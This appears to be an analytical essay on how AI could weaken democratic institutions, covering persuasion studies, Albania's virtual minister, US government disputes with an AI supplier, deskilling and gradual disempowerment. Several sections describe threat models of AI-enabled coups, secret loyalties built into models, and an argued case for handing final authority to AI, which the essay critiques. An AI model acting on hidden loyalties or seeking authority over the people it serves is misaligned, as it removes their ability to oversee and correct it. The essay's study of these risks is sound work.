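*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes seven ways in which AI could weaken democratic institutions. Public debate may narrow when many people rely on similar models, and assistants that flatter their users may harden the views those users already hold. AI can also produce more submissions than officials can read and more plausible claims than anyone can check. The other three risks are decisions that nobody can audit, developers' values entering government along with their products, and a general loss of citizens' bargaining power.

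The paper gives three reasons why nobody may be able to audit the decisions. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, whereas a court can cross-examine an official about her reasons. A model can also handle millions of cases, far too many to review individually, while a caseworker handles hundreds. Finally, trade secret law may prevent inspectors from examining the model at all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that officials can be opaque too, but argue that the combination overwhelms existing checks.

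They are probably right about the combination, but the argument leaves out that models are easier to test than officials. An inspector can give a model the same compensation claim a thousand times, changing only the claimant's street or surname, and see whether the award changes. No official would agree to that many repetitions. The obstacle to testing a model is therefore often permission rather than technology, and a council can require permission in the contract.

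Developers' values are harder to deal with. A company decides how its model treats sensitive subjects, which arguments the model presents as reasonable and which requests it refuses, and a government that buys the model gets these choices with it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the model works as intended. Buyers can often adjust a model through instructions or further training, so developers have the most influence over buyers that lack the staff to do this, which would include most town councils.

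### Whether AI can change political views

The referendum example assumes that an assistant can change some people's minds, and several recent experiments suggest that it can. In one, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 participants debate either GPT-4 or another person. When the model had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and education, it raised the odds of greater agreement by about 80% compared with a human debater. If the chance would otherwise have been 50%, this raises it to 64%.

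Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots before real elections. A conversation with one that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points.

In the largest study, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Special training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and different instructions up to 27%. Using larger models or personal details about the user made less difference. So whoever trained and instructed the model had the most control over how persuasive it was. The same methods also made the models' claims less accurate, so an inspector could look for inaccurate claims as a sign of their use.

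Points on an attitude scale do not translate directly into votes, and these participants had agreed to a conversation that most voters would never start. In a real campaign, both sides would have chatbots. Still, the assumption of one opponent in thirty does not seem excessive.

Influence may also arise when nobody is trying to persuade. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated model moved towards its opinion. The facilitators in the charity studies also shifted money without being instructed to. Rivals can read a slanted newspaper and object in public, but conversations with an assistant are private, so a slant that would be obvious across a million of them may go unnoticed in each one.

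### Albania's virtual minister

Edi Rama presented Diella, Albania's virtual minister for procurement, as a cure for favouritism. He called Albania "a country of cousins", El País reports, and argued that technology has no friends and accepts no coffees. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud.

Nobody has named a person who is legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to El País (Uruguay), and the opposition Democratic Party has taken the question to the Constitutional Court. The state agency AKSHI built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and runs it. Prosecutors allege that people in charge of AKSHI rigged tenders in return for bribes, so that a criminal group won contracts worth tens of millions of euros. They have charged the agency's director, who was placed under house arrest. No evidence has emerged that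 anyone used Diella in the alleged scheme.

A model's administrators can still favour their relatives. They could leave a bid out of the data or write a specification that only one firm can meet, and even an incorruptible model would then pick the wrong winner. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, warned that AI inside a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power.

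We cannot yet tell from Diella whether this happens in practice, because its role in tenders was still unclear a year after the appointment. Sources also differ on the timetable. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* quoted the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, as saying that AI would enter procurement that autumn, but *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, from the government's own Media and Information Agency, gives her aim as autumn of the following year. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that he also promised that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. If he keeps that promise, it would do more to prevent corruption than the fact that neither system has relatives to favour.

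### Two American disputes

Two disputes in the United States in 2026 show that a supplier and a government can each hold power over a model, and that each has reason to fear the other.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company replied that a narrow flaw did not justify withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

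The controls had a new legal basis, since the Commerce Department had not previously treated access to a model as an export, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. On June 26 the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the rule on Mythos 5. It lifted the controls nearly three weeks after imposing them, once Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026).

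A foreign council that had built its consultation around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight because of a decision in which its voters had no say. The government may have had good reasons, since Mythos 5 could find unknown weaknesses in software, but outsiders could not easily judge them. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* objects that a few people acted in private on evidence they did not publish. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, the administration had still not released its wider framework for AI models.

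The second dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop its concerns that the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which allowed the removal of Anthropic's Claude models from the Pentagon's systems. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the label two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

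According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough to uphold the designation that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that the model had refused, although the company had later resolved those problems. The court did not find that Anthropic had tampered with anything, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use.

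The ruling may not last. In August, a California court had struck down a parallel label as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. On November 18, the government asked the full appeals court not to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

The concern about a supplier's influence applies to almost any customer. If the Pentagon can reasonably fear what a supplier might do to its model, so can a town council, which has far less power to negotiate. Yet a supplier that can refuse to help with mass surveillance is also a check on the government. Stripping suppliers of all influence would give officials fuller control over the model, so reducing the concentration of power in suppliers can increase it in government.

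### Ruling without many people's help

Leaders have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and some of these people refuse. In a more alarming version of the objection, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that sufficiently capable AI could remove this need and let a small group seize power. They describe three routes. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others then trust. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

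Replacing staff with software can make it easier for a leader to abuse power, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a mayor wants to cancel an election and needs twenty officials to go along with it. If each has an independent 10% chance of refusing, all twenty comply only about 12% of the time. If software that always obeys replaces fifteen of them, the remaining five all comply about 59% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, because one person's refusal encourages others, but that gives the mayor another reason to involve fewer people.

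Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that power could also concentrate gradually. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, labour and military service. States that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable, and the same might be true of a state that relied on automated work. In the past, citizens who lost influence in one area could often make up for it in another, for example by striking when they could not vote. But AI could weaken their economic, political, military and ideological power at the same time.

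Both arguments depend on AI that can replace people in many roles, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe autonomous military systems as still largely in development. The comparison with oil is also imperfect, because a government that owns an oil field controls the income directly, while an automated economy might have many owners. An AI could even be harder to recruit for a coup than a clerk, because nobody can threaten its family. But it would refuse only the orders its makers had trained it to refuse, and a leader with access to its training could train it to obey them.

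AI advice alone gives nobody this kind of power, because people still carry out the decisions. But it can help concentrate power by reducing the number of staff involved. If a town lets one officer with an AI tool do the work of twenty on its consultations, it saves money but loses nineteen people who might have noticed that something was wrong.

### Several suppliers and open models

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose that in the referendum example five assistants share the users equally and only one is slanted. The slanted one reaches 612 opponents and persuades about 20 of them, and the charge fails by 4,920 votes to 5,080. Competing suppliers also have a commercial reason to expose slant in one another's assistants.

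This works only if the suppliers differ. Models from different companies share many errors and may share a slant. Companies in one country also answer to the same government. Mondaq reports that on the day the Commerce Department relaxed its rule on Mythos 5, another developer said it was limiting the release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer more protection. A supplier cannot withdraw or update a copy that the town keeps on its own computers. Keeping such a copy would have protected a council from a withdrawal like the one in June, and it prevents the unwanted updates that worried the appeals court. But the copy still contains whatever the developer put in during training, including any secret loyalty.

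Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add three other limits. The chips still come from a few companies. Public bodies tend to buy whatever comes with support and a contract. And when several governments adapt a model together, someone has to decide whose values it should reflect. A town could leave most of the technical work to a regional body, but it would need a way to hold that body accountable.

### Published instructions, audits and citizens chosen by lot

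Publishing a system's instructions takes little effort and deals with the most obvious abuses. If the council has to publish the weight it gives to health, the families on the hill can see that it is 0.63 and demand to know why it isn't 0.62. But publication does not reveal what the model learned in training, and residents also need proof that the published instructions are the ones in use. The records that make a summary traceable would help provide that proof if someone other than the supplier held them.

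Audits work best when the auditor knows where to look. The inspector who checked 100 responses at random would probably miss the misfiled complaints about tenants, but one who searched the original responses for "tenant" and checked 100 of the 220 matches would expect to find about ten mistakes. A tenants' association would know to ask for that search, so the people affected should be able to start an audit, not only the council that bought the tool. Secret loyalties are much harder to find, because they may appear only in rare circumstances that no auditor thinks to test.

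A council that chooses its own auditor can choose a friendly one. One answer is a panel of residents chosen by lot, which lobbyists cannot pack with their own people. In a random panel of 40, a group that makes up a tenth of the town has only about a 1.5% chance of getting no seat. The panel could approve the questions, appoint the auditor and stop the use of a tool it did not trust, without needing to understand how the model works.

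Some evidence suggests that ordinary people can help set a model's principles too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work in which a representative sample of the public drafted a model's guiding principles. The resulting model did about as well on safety tests as one with the developer's principles, and showed less bias. Engineers still did the training, so the panel would have to trust them or have someone check them.

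Officials can weaken a panel by choosing who briefs it, ignoring its advice or disbanding it. If its members prepare by asking the assistant they are supposed to oversee, the assistant's developer can influence the oversight. The panel therefore needs its own budget, human advisers and a legal power to halt a system, but councils seldom grant such powers.

### Cheap advice for people without lobbyists

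Defenders of AI can reply that the objection compares AI-augmented decision-making with a fair democracy that does not exist. Organised and wealthy groups already have the most influence over public decisions, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept. Democracy was also in trouble before AI could have had much effect. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the level of democracy experienced by the average person had returned to its 1985 level by 2024, and that since 2009 more people have lived in countries moving towards autocracy than in countries moving away from it.

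AI could narrow the gap. A developer who wants to build on the flood plain can pay consultants £5,000 to read the council's 300-page plan and write a response, which a tenants' association usually cannot afford. If a model does a similar job for £20, the association can afford a response too. Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, argues that AI makes it cheaper for citizens to draft laws and gather signatures for a popular vote, which he regards as a safety valve when representatives ignore the public.

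Altman also fears that the same tools will let well-funded groups manufacture popular demand. Which effect is larger depends partly on how the council judges the letters it receives. A first good brief helps the tenants much more than a second, so cheap advice helps them most when officials respond to the quality of an argument. If officials respond to volume, the developer can generate a thousand different letters and leave the tenants worse off than before. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that officials who receive so many letters may introduce fees and complicated forms, which would keep out the people with the least money and time. A council can avoid much of this by using letters as a source of arguments and facts, and measuring support with a random sample of residents.

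The reply is strong against anyone who wants to keep AI out of politics to protect equality, but weaker against the worry about control. The landowner, the newspaper and the trade union that dominate a town today have different interests and can expose one another. If the developer and the tenants both rely on the same assistant, its supplier has influence over both sides. The tenants may still be better off than without any help, but they would be safer with a model that the developer's supplier does not control.

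## The objection from loss of human agency

AI could weaken people's control over their own affairs even if no supplier or official misused it. Suppose a city has let an AI draft its budget for twenty years. By standards nearly all residents share, every budget has been better than the one the council would have written, and the council has approved every one unchanged.

Agency is people's capacity to form their own judgements, act on them and change the arrangements they live under. The city's people may have lost the skill to tell a good budget from a bad one. They may have lost control and be unable to go back to writing their own budgets. Or they may have lost their standing as the people who decide, because the budgets, even if good, are no longer theirs.

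A city can suffer one of these losses without the others. Officers who write a practice budget every year keep the skill, even if the council never uses their work. A council that could drop the AI tomorrow but never considers doing so has kept control, though it may have lost standing.

Twenty unanimous approvals do not show what the city has lost, because a council that studied every line and found nothing to change would have the same voting record as one that never opened the document. An auditor could test for skill by hiding faults in a copy of the budget and seeing who notices, and the city could test for control by writing one year's budget without the AI.

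### Loss of skill

Experienced doctors can get worse at unaided work within months of starting to use AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time in the three months before the centres introduced it, and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study was not a randomised trial, so patients in the two periods may have differed.

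People also learn less when AI does the work for them. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers scored 127% higher in practice, and their exam scores were not significantly lower.

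Adults learning a job show a similar pattern. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. The group with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the group without one, and did not finish significantly faster.

None of these studies tested councillors or lasted for years. The results with the hint-giving tutor also suggest that the loss depends heavily on how people use AI. Losing a skill can also be harmless. Few people can still extract a square root by hand, but this rarely matters because calculators are reliable and anyone can check the answer by multiplying.

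A budget is harder to check. Suppose one AI budget in fifty hides a serious fault, and the city's officers at first catch 80% of these faults. They then miss one every 250 years on average. If the officers lose practice and catch only 20%, they miss one about every 60 years. If the AI also improves, so that only one budget in 200 has such a fault, the figure returns to 250 years. Residents are then as safe as before, but they depend on an improvement that their own officers can no longer confirm. We know that the city's budgets are always better only because we assumed it for this example, whereas its residents would have to trust someone else's judgment.

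### When nobody has a reason to check

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to explain how a society could lose the ability to check AI even though each person relies on it sensibly. People can work through every argument themselves, accept the AI's output by default, or do something in between. They adjust their approach depending on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Fluent answers hide errors, so people who mainly want to get a lot done tend to settle on accepting the output by default.

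Hila treats the choice between checking and accepting as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does better by cooperating but each person gains by not cooperating. Suppose ten city departments rely on the AI's figures. Checking its figures takes a department three days, and each check saves each of the ten departments one day of correcting mistakes later. If all ten check, each gains seven days (10 − 3). A department that skips its check while the other nine do theirs gains nine days, and one that checks alone loses two. Whatever the others do, skipping leaves a department two days better off, so none checks and all ten gain nothing.

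Lost skill makes this harder to undo. If officers who are out of practice need twelve days for a check, each department would lose two days even if all ten checked. The council would have no immediate reason to make them check, although it would have had a very good one a few years earlier.

Hila writes the value of delegating to AI, when *n* people do so, as

*P*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*.

Here *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort it takes, and *r* is the advantage of working the same way as everyone else. Quality falls once enough people delegate, because errors spread and fewer people can spot them. But effort also falls, so delegating can remain attractive. If careful work scores 80 and takes four hours, it earns 20 points an hour. Delegated work that takes one hour earns more as long as its quality stays above 20, and the *rn* term lowers this threshold further. Hila calls this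 lock-in, because careful workers who hold out fall behind.

Lock-in is only one of the outcomes Hila considers plausible. A minority who care about accuracy or understanding may keep checking, and groups that openly discuss how to use AI may hold their members to a standard. Institutions can also require people to disclose their use of AI and document their sources, and enforce these rules with audits and penalties. In the example, a penalty worth more than two days would make checking the better choice for every department.

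The model isn't based on data, and its most important assumption is that quality eventually falls as more people delegate. If AI systems improve faster than errors accumulate, the dilemma may never arise. But the model shows why a city can't rely on its officers' good sense to preserve their skills, since each department is being reasonable when it skips the check.

### Loss of control

Competition could make it too costly for people to take decisions back. In Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the argument has six steps:

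1. Economies, states and cultures largely give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI can also pursue whatever these systems already reward more effectively, including things that harm people.
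5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when companies use their profits to change the law.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Unlike capture by a few people, this loss of agency doesn't require anyone to plan it, and no AI has to rebel. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives his own view that if a company's AI systems can research, negotiate, invest and manufacture better without human help, its managers have a strong incentive to stop interfering. Similarly, lenders might charge the city less interest if no councillor has amended its budget. Keeping the council's own budget staff would then cost more each year.

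The obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI replaces most jobs and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income. This protects people from poverty, but it leaves them dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that rules limiting AI give up some of its benefits, and that the incentive to get round a rule grows with the benefits lost.

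The milder version of their scenario looks much like the city. People may be richer than ever, with less crime and better services, and still have less and less say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues offer several partial measures, including AI delegates that would argue for people's interests and ways to track how many major decisions AI makes, but they say nobody has a plausible concrete plan for stopping the process.

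Critics can challenge the second step by pointing out that states look after people whose work they do not need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, and that Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil revenue. But pensioners vote and have working relatives, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. These cases show that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them, but not how long they can do so.

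*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption needs defending, because AI development depends on power stations, chip factories, investors and governments, all of which a social crisis could disrupt. Mass unemployment might bring down the governments that allowed it long before people had lost their influence. But a crisis could also hurt people without restoring their influence, so this criticism weakens the prediction of a smooth decline more than the concern about control.

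Another reply is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger and act together against it. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, since AI delegates are among their proposals. But a city that knows it is becoming dependent may still lose too much by stopping alone, so the reply works only if AI also helps cities or countries reach binding agreements. It is therefore easy to believe that the incentives in the argument exist, but much less certain that their effects would be permanent.

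### Loss of standing

Even if the city had kept its skills and could drop the AI whenever it liked, some critics would object that its budgets are not really its own.

The philosopher John Danaher describes a problem of this kind in his 2016 article "The Threat of Algocracy", where algocracy means rule by algorithm. He argues that for a public decision to be legitimate, people must be able to take part in the procedure and understand it, even if the result is good. Governments have a reason to rely on algorithms because they can improve results, but this reliance can leave people less able to participate in decisions and understand them. Danaher considers resisting such systems, which would mean giving up better results, and accommodating them, for example by having people review their output or by improving people's ability to keep up. He doubts that either would succeed without sacrificing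 other things we value.

Danaher modelled his argument on Estlund's discussion of rule by the wise. Estlund argues that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule, and this applies to an AI as much as to a human expert. If the city's AI produced better budgets for twenty years, its competence in finance would be hard to doubt, but a resident who does not share the majority's standards could still reasonably ask why its judgement should bind her.

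Relying on an AI is in one respect easier to justify than relying on human experts. Estlund objects to giving educated people more votes partly because it ranks some citizens above others. Using an AI need not do this, although the people who train it may gain influence. The council can also adopt the AI's budget by an ordinary vote. The budget's authority then comes from the vote, provided that councillors could have rejected the budget and would have done so if they had found good reason.

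Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, argues that citizens are also owed recognition by other people. Sorota takes from Francis Fukuyama, and ultimately Hegel, the idea that people want others to acknowledge them as free and equal as well as to treat them well. When a resident confronts an official, the official can respect or insult her, but an AI can do neither. Sorota writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed", so a clear explanation would not meet this objection, though it would go a long way towards meeting Danaher's concern about understanding.

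This argument is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A family whose house will be demolished for a flood barrier may reasonably want the official who tells them to hear them out. The argument is weaker for a city's budget, since few residents ever meet an official to discuss it, and a form letter hardly recognises them even if a human official wrote it. Sorota concedes that representative government already trains citizens to defer, and wants AI to help them deliberate instead, for example through translation and plain summaries.

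Sorota also cites the Dutch benefits scandal, in which automated systems contributed to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The government resigned over it in 2021. The scandal shows what happens when officials stop questioning a system that is wrong, but it is weaker evidence that people lose something when the system is right, as in the city example. Residents who care only about results will say that they have lost nothing, while others will feel comfortable but without a say in how the city is run.

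### The case for handoff

Some people think AI should eventually have the final say over important decisions, an arrangement known as handoff. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes the fullest case for it in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AI could be more virtuous than people because developers can try to train it to be as compassionate and honest as possible, whereas evolution did not design people to be good. A more intelligent AI would also make fewer mistakes about difficult questions, and it could act in time if new technology creates dangers too quickly for people to respond.

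The argument also relies on the fact that nearly every past society accepted practices that now seem monstrous. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid serious moral error. An AI that kept reflecting on ethics might correct mistakes that we cannot see. Bentham's Bulldog is particularly concerned that people might ignore the suffering of digital minds, which might one day vastly outnumber humans.

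On this view, advice alone would not be enough because people tend to ignore moral advice they dislike. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong, for example, often keep eating it. Letting people veto a wiser AI would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Human input has sometimes made AI forecasts less accurate. But chess players agree on what counts as winning, while residents arguing over who should pay for the flood barrier disagree about what a good outcome would be.

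Bentham's Bulldog answers the charge that handoff would disenfranchise people by arguing that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff. Voters let representatives decide most things, and few people object that children cannot vote. Handoff might even come about by giving digital minds political rights. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

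The comparison between AI and elected representatives supports delegation that people can revoke. Voters can dismiss a councillor who disappoints them, and she has to live under the rules she makes. The comparison would be fairly close if residents could vote every four years to replace the city's AI and could still run the city without it. It would no longer hold once residents had lost both of those abilities.

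If digital minds can suffer, excluding them entirely from voting would be hard to defend. But if they had equal votes, anyone who could copy an AI could create voters. In a city with 500,000 human voters, someone could create a digital majority by running 500,001 copies, so power would go to whoever owned the most computers.

### Whether anyone could verify the conditions

Bentham's Bulldog does not propose handing over today's systems, and lists six conditions that AI should meet first.

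| Condition | Possible evidence | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment: no hidden aims | Good behaviour when it could misbehave, or a study of its internal workings | It may behave well because it suspects a test |
| Philosophical ability | Ratings by philosophers, and benchmarks | Philosophers disagree about the answers |
| No lock-in: it stays willing to revise its values | It changes its mind when given good arguments | It may stop doing so once it has power |
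| Coherence: stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Consistent answers over time | Someone has to decide which reasons are good |
| Intelligence suited to the decisions | Scores on difficult tasks | Effects that take decades have no score yet |
| A record of good decisions | Running a company, then a period of deciding together with people | Success at low stakes may not carry over |

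Intelligence and a record of decisions are the easiest to verify, at least where there is a ground truth. The city could compare twenty years of revenue forecasts with what it collected. Philosophical ability is much harder to judge, because an AI that surpassed the best philosophers would sometimes disagree with them, and they could not always tell whether it was right. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking the AI whether objective moral truths exist once people are assured of its ability, but its answer would be only as trustworthy as that assurance.

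If there are no such truths, the AI is supposed to follow a compromise among the moral theories that people would accept after ideal reflection. Nobody can observe what they would accept, so the AI would have to estimate how much support each theory would get. People could not check its estimates against any vote.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests requiring the leading companies' AI systems to agree before they act, so that no single company could impose its values. That would guard against one company's bias but not against errors the systems share.

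The case for handing decisions to AI for the sake of speed also conflicts with the requirement that AI first build a long track record. A society that tests AI carefully for decades will, in the meantime, have to make its urgent decisions without handing them over. If testers delegate too much before the tests are finished, they may also lose the skills they need to do the testing.

Mistakes would matter less if people could take power back. Bentham's Bulldog recommends a legal process for this if handoff comes early, but also says that a full handoff would eventually give AI control of the legal system. People could then reverse the handoff only if the AI cooperated. The essay replies that leaving people in charge is risky too, since they have locked in harmful institutions. That is true, but later generations overturned many of those institutions, partly because rulers still needed people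 to obey them.

The conditions therefore give good reasons to extend an AI's responsibilities step by step where people can measure the results, but they do not yet include a test that would justify an irreversible transfer of power.

### The dispute among AI company leaders

In late November 2026, the companies that build the most capable AI systems quarrelled publicly over handing authority to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect people to hand authority to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases they should. Mills also quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made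 worse decisions.

Rivals had already spoken out without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on November 22 that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that having to give up all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

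Amodei replied on November 25 that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In his post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares government by AI to autocracy. He argues that even if autocrats decided faster or better, which he doubts, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He distinguishes this from letting AI do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks such uses will save many lives but may need limits where they threaten jobs or where AI builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

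The leaders' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, as Castro observes of Altman and Amodei. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. All of these companies profit from automating more work and also need the public's trust, so their statements are weak evidence of what the companies will do.

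On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people in the industry accept a future in which AI sidelines humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If Ball is right, many of them might support limits that they believed could work.

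Amodei's distinction is clear at the extremes, but the city's budget falls between them because drafting it is a task, while deciding how to divide money between schools and flood defences is part of governing. An AI that drafts the whole budget does both unless the council sets the priorities first. The council could decide that no school will close and that flood defences come before new roads, have the AI find the best budget within those limits, and ask for two alternatives that differ in who gains and who pays. The council would then be making the choice, even if it accepted the AI's recommendation every year.

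Delegating separate tasks to AI can also add up to letting it govern. The city might let one AI draft the budget, another plan the roads and a third decide benefit claims, each for good reasons. If the road plan and the benefit rules already commit most of the money, the council will have little left to decide when the budget arrives. The council would need to review all three arrangements together and keep enough people who understand them that it could end any of them.
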